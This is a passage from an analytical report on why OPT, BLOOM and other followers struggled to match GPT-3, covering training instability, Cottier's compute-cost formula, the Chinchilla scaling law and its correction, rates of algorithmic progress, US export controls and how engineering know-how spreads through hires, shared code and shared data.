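While struggling with the 104-billion-parameter model, BigScience added a layer just after the one that turns each token into a list of numbers. The new layer normalises each list by subtracting its average and dividing by its spread, then applies learned adjustments. This prevents any token's list from being far larger than the others', and training became much more stable.

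The layer also seems to make a model less accurate. In the ablations, a model without it scored 43.46 and one with it 42.24. Le Scao and colleagues didn't establish why, but normalisation discards some information. The lists (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so the tenfold difference between them is lost. A model might have used that difference, for example to mark some words as more important.

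BigScience knew about the penalty but kept the layer because it feared losing the whole run. *BLOOM* acknowledges that bfloat16 may have made the layer unnecessary. Yang thinks BigScience hadn't realised how much the switch to bfloat16 mattered. Yang may be right, but BigScience could only have been sure by training a very large model without the layer, and it had a fixed allocation of computer time.

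Judging by the same ablations, BLOOM probably benefited from its method of representing token order. Its developers used ALiBi, a newer method that scored 43.70, against 41.71 for the older one used in GPT-3 and OPT. If the two effects simply added up, BLOOM gained about 2.0 points from ALiBi and lost 1.2 from the extra normalisation layer, so that layer alone can hardly explain why BLOOM fell short of GPT-3.

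### Keeping OPT's training run going

Meta published OPT's 114-page logbook so that other researchers could "more easily build on our work", according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* use the logbook to show how training a very large model differs from training a small one.

Meta gave the OPT-175B team 1,024 GPUs for three months. According to the logbook, leaving them idle cost $2,500 an hour, so the team had little time to search for good settings. A bug in the code that split the model's layers across chips made some of the early trials useless. The team mostly fell back on settings other groups had published, and found that settings that worked in small models didn't always suit the large one. It began one full-scale run, number 11, but abandoned it for another after seeing how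 the loss behaved.

Hardware failures during OPT-175B's training led to at least 35 manual restarts, and Zhang and colleagues estimated that there were more than 70 automatic ones. They replaced more than 100 machines in two months. For a manual restart, they paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, isolated them, and resumed from the last saved copy of the model. BLOOM's developers had one or two GPU failures a week. They saved a copy every three hours and had spare machines that took over automatically. OPT-175B used 2.6 times as many chips, but its training restarted about twelve times a week, so the number of chips explains only part of the difference.

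None of this should have made OPT a worse model. Resuming from a saved copy loses some hours of work, but the weights are the same as before the failure.

The remedies for loss divergences, however, changed how OPT learned. When the loss started to climb, the engineers typically saw two other warning signs at about the same time. The loss-scaling factor was collapsing towards zero, which meant calculations were repeatedly overflowing, and the values coming out of the model's last layer were shooting up. A copy of the model saved after the trouble began was no use, so they went back to one saved when the factor was still at least 1, and after which the last layer's values had come down instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each step adjusts the parameters, and restarted. This allowed OPT to recover and continue training.

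Anyone can follow that procedure once it is written down, but the team had to work it out during the run by noticing which signs appeared together. It also tried other remedies. Early on, it lowered the limit on the size of the error signals from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. It replaced AdamW, the method that turns error signals into adjustments, with a simpler one, but progress soon stalled and it switched back. Resetting the loss-scaling factor fixed only some divergences. A newer version of the training software slowed the growth of the last layer's values.

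The OPT-175B team may have caused some of the divergences by setting the learning rate too high. An excessive rate makes a run less stable, and developers usually give larger models lower rates. Zhang and colleagues did so for most of their models, but they list a peak rate of 0.00012 for OPT-175B, compared with 0.00008 for their 66-billion-parameter model. BLOOM's rate was 0.00006. Nobody has tested whether a lower rate from the start would have avoided some of the divergences.

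Yang suspects that these changes during the run are one reason OPT fell short. He contrasts it with PaLM, where Google just restarted from about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. But OPT may have needed so many changes because its run was already going badly, and it might have turned out worse without them. Testing this would mean paying for the whole run again without the changes.

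### What kind of knowledge was missing

The table sorts the main proposed causes by the kind of knowledge the developers lacked, if they lacked any.

| Proposed cause | Evidence that it weakened the model | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier (OPT) | Indirect, from tests of different corpora | Explicit knowledge, partly withheld |
| No quality classifier (BLOOM) | Indirect, from the same tests | Nothing; a deliberate choice |
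| Duplicate text (OPT) | Yang's conjecture | A fact about the Pile that few people had noticed |
| Narrow mix of sources (OPT) | Yang's conjecture about diversity in general | A way to train stably on the rest, perhaps tacit |
| Many languages (BLOOM) | Tested in small models | Nothing; a deliberate choice |
| Float16 (OPT) | BigScience's experience, not a controlled test | Tacit knowledge of the kind one sentence could pass on |
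| Extra normalisation layer (BLOOM) | Tested in small models | A fact not yet known: whether bfloat16 made it unnecessary |
| Changes during the run (OPT) | Yang's conjecture | Tacit judgement |

Several of these entries are debatable. OpenAI had described its quality classifier in outline but released neither the program nor the text, so others knew what to do but couldn't copy the result. The number format resembles the capacitor lead in Collins's laser, a detail nobody had stressed enough because the people who got it right had no reason to think about it. Bfloat16 was the default on Google's own chips, so Google's engineers could avoid the problem without ever having encountered it.

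Judging when to step in during a training run is the closest thing here to a skill that people can only learn by doing. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its engineers had that skill in 2020 or were lucky. As Yang points out, the GPT-3 paper doesn't explain how they dealt with instability.

Knowledge that is tacit for one team can also become explicit for the next. Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) uses lessons from runs on the laboratory's supercomputers to teach newcomers about hardware failures, saved copies and automatic restarts. But written advice helps only if teams follow it. When Marin, an open project, was training a 32-billion-parameter model, the loss spiked and never fully came back down. Its developers first tried skipping the step that had caused the trouble, then a different method of adjusting the parameters. When both failed, they added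 a normalisation step inside the model that other developers already used. They admitted that they had been "too proud, too foolish to try" it earlier.

Of the two weaknesses BigScience measured, one came from a deliberate choice and the other from a precaution whose drawback it knew. Float16 and the changes during the run seem the most likely to reflect missing tacit knowledge, but they are among the causes that nobody has tested properly. So the evidence doesn't show that tacit knowledge was the main thing the developers of OPT and BLOOM lacked, though it doesn't rule this out for OPT.

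### LLaMA-13B

In February 2023, the month of Yang's post, Meta announced the LLaMA family of models. LLaMA-13B had 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as GPT-3. Its developers trained it on a trillion tokens, all from publicly available sources, and reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's total.

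LLaMA-13B did this without OpenAI's private text. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites, used it to filter web pages, and removed duplicate lines. They also adopted design improvements from other groups' papers. Data was a real barrier for OPT, but a team could overcome it with public text and methods that others had mostly published.

LLaMA-13B also benefited from research published in March 2022, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Neither OpenAI in 2020 nor OPT's developers had known this. Le Scao and colleagues calculated that, for BLOOM's budget, the research would have recommended a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, though they doubted they could have found enough good text in so many languages. OpenAI had made the same mistake with GPT-3, so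 the mistake can't explain why OPT and BLOOM were weaker. But the research does explain how a follower could catch up without first learning what had gone wrong with the earlier copies.

LLaMA's success counts against the claim that the gap was mainly due to tacit knowledge, at least if that means followers needed OpenAI's unwritten skills to match GPT-3. But LLaMA's developers changed the training text, the length of training and the model's design at once, so their success doesn't show which change mattered most. They also compared their model with GPT-3 largely on scores that OpenAI had published, which had already complicated judgments of OPT. LLaMA-13B was also much easier to keep stable than a model with 175 billion parameters, so it partly avoided the need for the skills that OPT's team had struggled to acquire.

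Meta seemed to have those skills by then. The largest LaMA model had 65 billion parameters and took more compute to train than GPT-3. Meta had trained OPT a year earlier, and at least one of OPT's lead developers, Naman Goyal, also worked on LLaMA. A cleaner test would be a company that had the same public papers and as many chips but employed nobody who had trained a large model before.

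## How much compute a follower needs, and how fast the need falls

How much a follower must spend on chips depends partly on whom it employs, because less experienced engineers get less work out of each chip and lose more time to failed runs. Cottier put this into a simple formula for a project's total spending on compute:

B = K × Q × C × D / U

B is the budget and Q is the compute of the final training run, in FLOP. C is the price per FLOP of renting a chip by the hour, assuming it always runs at peak speed. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the formula divides by U, the utilisation. A run at 40 per cent of peak speed costs two and a half times as much as it would at peak speed.

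D is the fraction of the full hourly price that the developer pays. Google Cloud took 37 per cent off for customers who committed to a year, which made D 0.63, and Cottier assumed that D falls to 0.3 for developers who own their chips. K is the project's total compute, including experiments, tests and failed runs, divided by the compute used in its final run.

### What GPT-3 would have cost in 2022

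Cottier worked out what it would take to rebuild GPT-3 by May 2022 on A100 chips. GPT-3's training run took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, and an A100 on Google Cloud cost about $0.0026 per 10¹⁵ FLOP at peak speed, or a little under $3 an hour. At full price, with the chips always running at peak speed, the final run would have cost about $816,000. The table shows the values Cottier thought three kinds of team could achieve and the resulting costs.

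| | Leading AI laboratory | Start-up with experienced engineers | Four people with limited experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget available | $1 million | $3 million | $10 million |
| Utilisation (U) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier for experiments and failures (K) | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Fraction of full price paid (D) | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Calculated cost | $0.98 million | $2.9 million | $8.6 million |

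A team has to be excellent at everything to do it for $1 million. Cottier knew of only one developer, Google, that had reached a utilisation of about 0.5, with PaLM. A K of 2 requires the team to know almost exactly how to succeed at the first attempt. Cottier thought four people could manage with $10 million if they had two years' experience between them of training models with billions of parameters. But such a team was unlikely to get that much money unless it already worked at an AI company or found a sponsor.

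The small team pays nearly nine times as much as the leading laboratory for the same model. Its lower utilisation multiplies the cost by 1.7, its extra experiments and failures by 2.5, and its more expensive chips by 2.1. The first two factors reflect differences in know-how, and together they raise the cost about fourfold. These figures are Cottier's judgements of what each team could do, not measurements, and he was 70 per cent confident that the general picture was right to within a factor of two.

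Real cases vary more than the figures in the table. EleutherAI reached a utilisation of 0.375 with GPT-NeoX-20B and spent only a third of its compute on preliminary work, which gives a K of 1.5. That is better than Cottier expected of the best laboratories, but EleutherAI had already trained several smaller models. Stella Biderman, a main contributor, told him that the team "probably got a bit lucky". A researcher at a large AI company told him that a team learning to build such a model from scratch might well need ten times as much compute for preliminary work as for the final run, which would make K about 11.

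The formula leaves out salaries. Cottier estimated that ten engineers at $150,000 a year would cost $750,000 for six months, and more if they insisted on contracts of a year or two. That adds little to the cost of a project with $10 million for chips, but it nearly doubles the cost of the $1 million project, which is also the one that needs the best engineers.

### What a demonstration saves

A demonstration alone can lower K, because a follower can skip experiments that would only test whether the approach works at all. It doesn't change Q, C, D or U, since knowing that GPT-3 exists doesn't make chips cheaper or keep them busy.

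Suppose that skipping experiments of that sort would cut the small team's preliminary compute by a quarter, a figure invented for illustration. Preliminary compute would then fall from four times that of the final run to three times, K would fall from 5 to 4, and the cost would fall from $8.6 million to $6.9 million. Hiring someone who could raise utilisation from 0.3 to 0.4 would save slightly more than skipping the experiments. The leading laboratory, whose K is only 2, would save an eighth of its costs by cutting its preliminary compute by the same share.

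This supports the sceptic's view that a demonstration saves little on the work itself. But the formula applies after somebody has agreed to provide a budget, and the demonstration seems to have mattered to DeepMind and Google mainly as a reason to spend the money.

A published method can reduce a follower's budget much more than a demonstration can, because it can lower Q. The best-documented example is DeepMind's March 2022 research on model size and the amount of training text, which LLaMA-13B benefited from.

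### The Hoffmann scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, studied how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between a larger model and more text. With the same compute, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. Earlier research had recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. For example, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers had therefore built ever larger models while training nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

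Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with earlier researchers to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during a run. The earlier researchers had used the same schedule for every model and measured some results partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have been with a schedule of the right length.

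They also fitted a formula for the loss, L, of a model with N parameters trained on T tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict text completely. The next term is the error from the model's limited size, and the last is the error from its limited training text. Cottier put GPT-3's figures into the formula, then looked for the model that would reach the same predicted loss with the least training compute.

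| | GPT-3 | Cheapest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 15 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.17 trillion |
| Unavoidable error | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Error from limited text | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP |

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable error came from training on too little text, so OpenAI had spent most of its compute on making the model larger, which helped little. The smaller model has more error due to its size but less due to limited text, and it takes a third of the compute.

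Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. On a broad set of exam questions it scored 67.5 per cent, more than seven points above Gopher.

This is almost purely explicit knowledge, since a reader needs only a couple of numbers to use it. As with LLaMA-13B, the smaller model takes less tacit knowledge to train. Cottier estimated that the final run would cost $290,000 on a developer's own chips (90 per cent interval $120,000 to $780,000), or $960,000 on rented chips at full price. In December 2022 Cottier thought even EleutherAI could by then build an equivalent, as long as it could collect about a trillion tokens of text.

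### How much the scaling law really saves

The threefold saving is probably too high, because the published formula was slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data for 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. They were working at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. When they fitted the formula again, they got

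L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed that their software had stopped before finding the best values. They had also rounded the exponents in the published formula, which made its predictions worse.

With the corrected formula, GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.01. The model that matches it with the least compute has about 41 billion parameters and trains on about 780 billion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 1.6 times less compute than GPT-3 used, instead of three times less. The corrected formula also gives 19 tokens per parameter, compared with 78 in Cottier's answer. That is closer to Chinchilla, which had 20, and to the original paper's other two methods, which pointed to about the same ratio.

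Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found a further ambiguity in how the original paper had counted parameters, with differences of up to 15.2 per cent. The ambiguity made almost no difference to the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, which stayed at around 20. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. A follower that wants to sell a product may therefore choose to spend more on training than the formula's minimum.

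Both versions of the formula predict that LLaMA-13B should be slightly worse than GPT-3, with a loss of 2.02 under the original and 2.05 under the corrected one. Meta reported that it was better on most benchmarks. The most likely reason is its filtered training text and improved design, which neither version takes into account. Loss is also an imperfect guide to benchmark scores, and DeepMind fitted the formula to its own collection of text. The scaling law was only one of several improvements that were reducing the compute needed to match GPT-3.

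### How fast the cost falls

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives Epoch's best-known estimate, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls roughly threefold a year. It also estimates the gain from the Hoffmann scaling law at 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 and four times for models the size of PaLM. Those two figures may be somewhat high, because the paper came out a month before Besiroglu and colleagues' correction to the law.

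Epoch has since estimated a faster fall, of about sixfold a year. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of more powerful AI, has estimated that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year for developers catching up with a level that someone else has already reached.

Chips get cheaper too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows by a factor of about 1.41 a year. If the cost of reaching a given level falls by a factor r each year, it takes log 10 / log r years to fall to a tenth. The table gives this time for each estimate.

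| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a tenth of the compute is enough | Years until a tenth of the money is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, slower | 3 times | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Epoch, faster | 6 times | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| MIRI, low end | 16 times | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| MIRI, high end | 60 times | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A model that costs $750 million today would cost $1 million in about four and a half years at the slowest of these estimated rates, and in a year and a half at the fastest.

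Part of the gap probably arises because the figures measure different things. The threefold figure is based on how well models predict text. A developer that wants to match a rival's benchmark scores can also choose training text to suit those tasks, train the model further on worked examples, or train it on the rival's own answers. All of these methods save compute, and some work only if another developer has gone first. But benchmark scores can overstate followers' abilities, because followers know which tests they will be judged on and can prepare for them. The MIRI figures may therefore be about right for matching a score but too high for matching a model's performance in general use.

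Pilz and colleagues give two examples that fit the slower rates. Training a program to recognise 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly four each year. In 2022 a company called Mosaic claimed that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what the original would have cost in 2020, which means the cost fell by a factor of a little over three each year. Mosaic sold training services, so it had a strong incentive to make the saving look large.

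All these rates describe the final run and don't measure K. A follower may need as many failed attempts to learn a method that uses little compute as one that uses a lot, although each failure then uses less compute.

### How much compute the leaders use

The level followers are trying to match also keeps rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is some 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

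OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the run took 90 to 120 days and estimates its cost at $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. The cost range follows from these figures, but they are press estimates, and OpenAI may pay less than the market price. If OpenAI's K is close to 3, the whole project used $1.5 billion to $3 billion worth of compute.

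A Blackwell chip peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second with 16-bit numbers. At a utilisation of 0.35, the run would have used roughly 6 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about twice that if OpenAI did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, so fivefold growth would have taken the largest run past 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time of Astra's release. Either the largest runs are now growing more slowly, or developers no longer disclose enough for outsiders to see the growth.

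The same prices show how much cheaper computing has become. At $3 an hour, a Blackwell chip costs about $0.00037 per 10¹⁵ FLOP at peak speed, a seventh of what Cottier's A100 cost in 2022. Compute per dollar has therefore more than doubled every two years, although Cottier used one cloud company's full list price and Infobae's figures are more like a market average. At peak speed, GPT-3's original training run would have cost $816,000 in 2022 and would cost about $116,000 now.

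Epoch AI gives two reasons why compute in the largest training runs could grow more slowly. First, it attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027 unless developers add chips faster. Second, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest runs. The leading developers can outpace the market for a while because, as Epoch AI points out, most of the world's AI compute probably belongs to other users. Once they have taken a much larger share, their training compute can't grow much faster than the supply of chips.

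For now, AI developers show little sign of restraint in their use of compute. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next model to need 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra. Huang gave no date, and he has a commercial interest in the forecast because Nvidia sells the chips.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders as well

Falling costs won't necessarily let everyone catch up, Pilz and colleagues explain, because the leaders benefit too. They describe training as two conversions. Developers turn money into computing at a rate that depends on the chips, and computing into performance at a rate that depends on the algorithms. Better chips or algorithms lower the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. A given amount of money also buys better performance, which they call the performance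 effect, so the leaders can move beyond the level that followers are reaching.

Suppose a follower spends a tenth as much as the leader, neither changes its spending, and both can use every improvement. At the slower of Epoch's rates, and with chips getting cheaper, the follower reaches the leader's present level in 1.6 years. By then the leader can do what would cost ten times its budget today, so the follower's models keep improving but stay 1.6 years behind.

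Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of fixed spending, since large developers have raised theirs much faster than anyone else. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, then by the time the follower reaches the leader's current level, 1.6 years from now, the leader has 13 times as much compute and uses it nearly six times as efficiently, which is equivalent to 75 times today's compute. After another 1.6 years, the follower is 2.3 years behind. A follower that instead raises its spending at the same rate as the leader, and so always has a tenth of the leader's compute, stays about ten months behind. A follower's ability to keep raising its spending therefore matters at least as much as how fast training gets cheaper.

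A lag in time is also a poor measure of how much worse the follower's model is. A developer that uses ten times the compute, and divides it well between model size and training text, lowers its model's avoidable error by only about a third, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected formula. Where customers would hardly notice the difference, the leader's advantage is worth little. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. Leaders have almost no room to improve on that, so the access effect lets everyone else catch up.

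In other uses, a slight advantage is worth a lot. A trading program a little faster than its competitors may take most of the profit, and a better legal argument can win a case. Some abilities also appear quite suddenly as models improve, and the leader may then have a market to itself until costs fall. A leader that loses its technical advantage can still keep its customers if its model is already built into the software they use.

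The assumption that everyone shares in improvements is also doubtful. OpenAI published the design, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of those details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that new methods increasingly stay with the companies that find them until they leak, employees change jobs, or someone else has the same idea. Google, Meta and Amazon also design their own chips, and probably get them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. A follower with slower access to new methods would fall further behind than these calculations imply. It would also learn a larger share of what it knows from the demonstration alone, since a company can't keep that secret while selling the product.

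### US export controls

Cottier's formula treats chips as something anyone with enough money can rent. This has not been entirely true for Chinese developers since October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It has tightened and loosened the rules several times since.

A restriction that only makes computing more expensive is a fairly weak barrier. Suppose a Chinese developer has to pay twice as much for its chips, and slower connections between them reduce utilisation from 0.4 to 0.3. The same computation then costs it about 2.7 times as much. At the slower of Epoch's rates, and with chips getting cheaper, the cost of reaching a given level falls by the same factor in about eight months.

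A limit on the number of chips is much harder to overcome. With 20,000 chips instead of 100,000, a run like Astra's would take between 450 and 600 days. A developer would do better to wait for more efficient methods before starting. It can still match an older model that way, but it can't match the newest one around the time it comes out.

Chinese developers have said that they are short of compute. In a 2024 interview, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that the company's problem was the ban on shipping advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company admitted that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to less training compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute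 to research on the next generation, while his own team used most of its compute to serve customers. That left his team with too little compute for a high K in the formula.

A developer that has fallen behind may want to blame its chips, and Chinese companies would benefit if the United States relaxed the rules. But a company has little to gain from announcing that its new model knows less than its competitors', so DeepSeek's admission is probably the most credible of the three.

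The export controls, however, have had many gaps. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with the first set of rules. The H800 calculates about as fast as the chip it replaced but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers used their know-how to partly make up for this, writing low-level software that kept the chips working while data was in transit. The United States banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023, but DeepSeek could keep using the ones it had. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad, and American prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases. Outsiders therefore have no reliable count of how many advanced chips these companies can use.

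Chinese developers have also kept producing good models. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware named DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 among the models offering "compelling levels of intelligence" at much lower prices than the leading ones. This shows that the controls have not shut Chinese developers out, but it doesn't contradict their complaints. With too few chips, they could still build good models but would find it harder to build the best one first. It is hard to say how much closer they would be with unlimited chips, because they may also lag for reasons unrelated to compute, such as lacking methods that their American rivals have never published.

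## How engineering know-how spreads between AI developers

Methods that a company never publishes can still reach its rivals, most directly when employees change jobs. Developers that are behind also read papers and training guides, reuse other people's code, download finished models, train on the answers of a rival's model and, more recently, use AI systems for some of the engineering.

### People who change jobs

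Engineering know-how can spread when a group of people changes employers. Several of GPT-3's builders, including Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They needed new training software, new text and their own chips, but by December they were publishing research on models of up to 52 billion parameters. EleutherAI had GPT-3's published settings but none of its builders, and it didn't announce its 20-billion-parameter model until February 2022. Anthropic also had far more money for chips, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its speed came from experience. Because so many colleagues left together, they probably took some of the shared judgement that Collins called collective.

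Microsoft has since hired much of a team at once from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle. Ai2's OLMo language models are fully open, meaning that it publishes the training code and data as well as the weights. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*, Microsoft wanted to depend less on OpenAI for its models, and its first recruits included Ai2's former chief executive and the head of the OLMo project. GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its Superintelligence team* later reported that Microsoft had hired at least ten people from Ai2, including the core of the OLMo team.

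Microsoft hired these people even though it could already download nearly everything they had produced. This suggests that they know a good deal that isn't in the files, although Microsoft may simply have wanted their future work. Some of what they know is probably about working with each other. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the later stages of OLMo's training, recalls in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he sent 40 per cent more messages than anyone else at the institute while getting two releases finished, and won an award called "The Cat Herder". That sort of knowledge is worth much less to an employer who hires the coordinator without the team.

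Ai2 kept its code and data, and in October 2026 it announced Olmo-core 3, a redesigned set of open tools for training large models. So Ai2 could still do this kind of work after the departures, though some of the new software may have been written before them.

California, home to most of the leading American developers, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A company that loses staff can sue over files and secrets but not over experience. A court can examine a copied file, but it would struggle to examine an engineer's memory of which settings had failed and why. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached employees to get xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, mainly because it described what the departing employees did rather than what OpenAI did, but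 let xAI file a new version.

Nobody seems to have measured how much time a good recruit saves. In Cottier's estimates for rebuilding GPT-3, a lack of know-how made compute about four times as expensive for a small team, adding roughly $6.5 million to a fairly small project. One recruit probably couldn't save all of that, but on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, saving even a small part of the extra cost would justify a very large salary.

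### Shared code

A model of GPT-3's size doesn't fit on one chip. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an A100 holds at most 80. Training also requires storing a gradient and running statistics for each parameter, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes. That fills 35 A100s, not counting the memory needed to process text. OpenAI wrote software to divide the work among chips but didn't release or explain it.

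Nvidia and Microsoft published code that helped other developers train large models. Nvidia released Megatron-LM in September 2019 and later extended it to much larger models. It splits the calculations within each layer among several chips, which must then combine their partial results. Microsoft's DeepSpeed saves memory differently, by having each chip store only its share of the running records used to update the model. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and AI21's model all built on Megatron-LM. Nvidia had a good reason to give the code away, since its users need chips, but it did not release the weights of its own Megatron model.

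Gokaslan, one of the two students who rebuilt GPT-2, later told the researcher Toby Shevlane that a high-school student could have done it with the Megatron code and enough money. Black, who used both tools for GPT-NeoX-20B, found them frustrating and slow to extend, though he was glad to have them and said Megatron-LM was "really fast". Their size and difficulty help to explain his frustration. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) rates both as hard for beginners and lists more than 90,000 lines of core code for each, compared with about 7,000 for TorchTitan, a newer alternative. Developers can use shared code without being able to write it themselves, but they need enough skill to adapt it because every developer's machines are somewhat different.

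Cottier estimated how much time published material saved developers who built similar models after GPT-3, and how much more time they would have saved if OpenAI had released everything.

| Material | Did OpenAI publish it? | Project | Time saved, or that it would have saved | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Yes | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| Training code | No | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
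| Training code | No | OPT-175B | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| Training text and the code to prepare it | No | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

These are one researcher's guesses, and EleutherAI's part-time volunteers would have taken longer on any task. Still, it makes sense that shared code mostly helps developers who are some way behind. Meta employed people who could write such code themselves, so it had less to gain from OpenAI's. Cottier was also 90 per cent confident that when training code for an existing model is published a year or more late, the leading developers gain no more than a month.

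### Shared text

Sharing training text seems to help other developers at least as much as sharing code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), Ai2's paper on its second generation of models, compares many models on the same ten tests. The first OLMo, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 38.3. DCLM, a model of the same size from another open project, averaged 56.9 with the same amount of compute. DCLM's developers had focused on selecting better web pages, which probably explains most of the difference, though the models differ in other ways. Ai2 then used DCLM's web text to train OLMo 2, whose 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.9 with 1.8 times as much compute as either earlier model.

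Sharing data can also pass on faults. Marin, the open project whose 32-billion-parameter model had trouble with loss spikes, trained the model on a collection of mathematics text from Ai2 that included questions from a standard test. Developers normally expect this to inflate a model's score on the test, but Marin's model scored about 22 points below the worst of the models it was compared with, because it had learned the questions in one format and was tested on them in another. The team removed the collection and repeated the last stage of training.

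### What the training guides add

Research papers tend to describe the final method and leave out the failures that came before it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a co-author of the *Smol Training Playbook*, says in the summary of a lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". The playbook is an attempt to record those decisions. It describes how Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 chips for about a month.

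The guide gives a full account of the compute used, which developers rarely disclose. The final run took 276,480 chip-hours, and experiments, debugging and an abandoned first attempt took another 161,280. In Cottier's formula that makes K about 1.6, better than the 2 he assumed for a leading laboratory. But the model was small, and the team had trained several others and already had a recipe that worked.

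The abandoned attempt shows what experience contributes. To fit the model in memory, the engineers split each layer between two chips. Their software gave both chips the same seed, the number that determines the random starting values, so the two halves of each layer started out correlated. The loss fell normally, but after about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on tests than an earlier 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage. The engineers had already tested almost everything else separately, so they found the fault within a day and corrected it by adding each chip's number to the seed. The restart and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as many as the final run.

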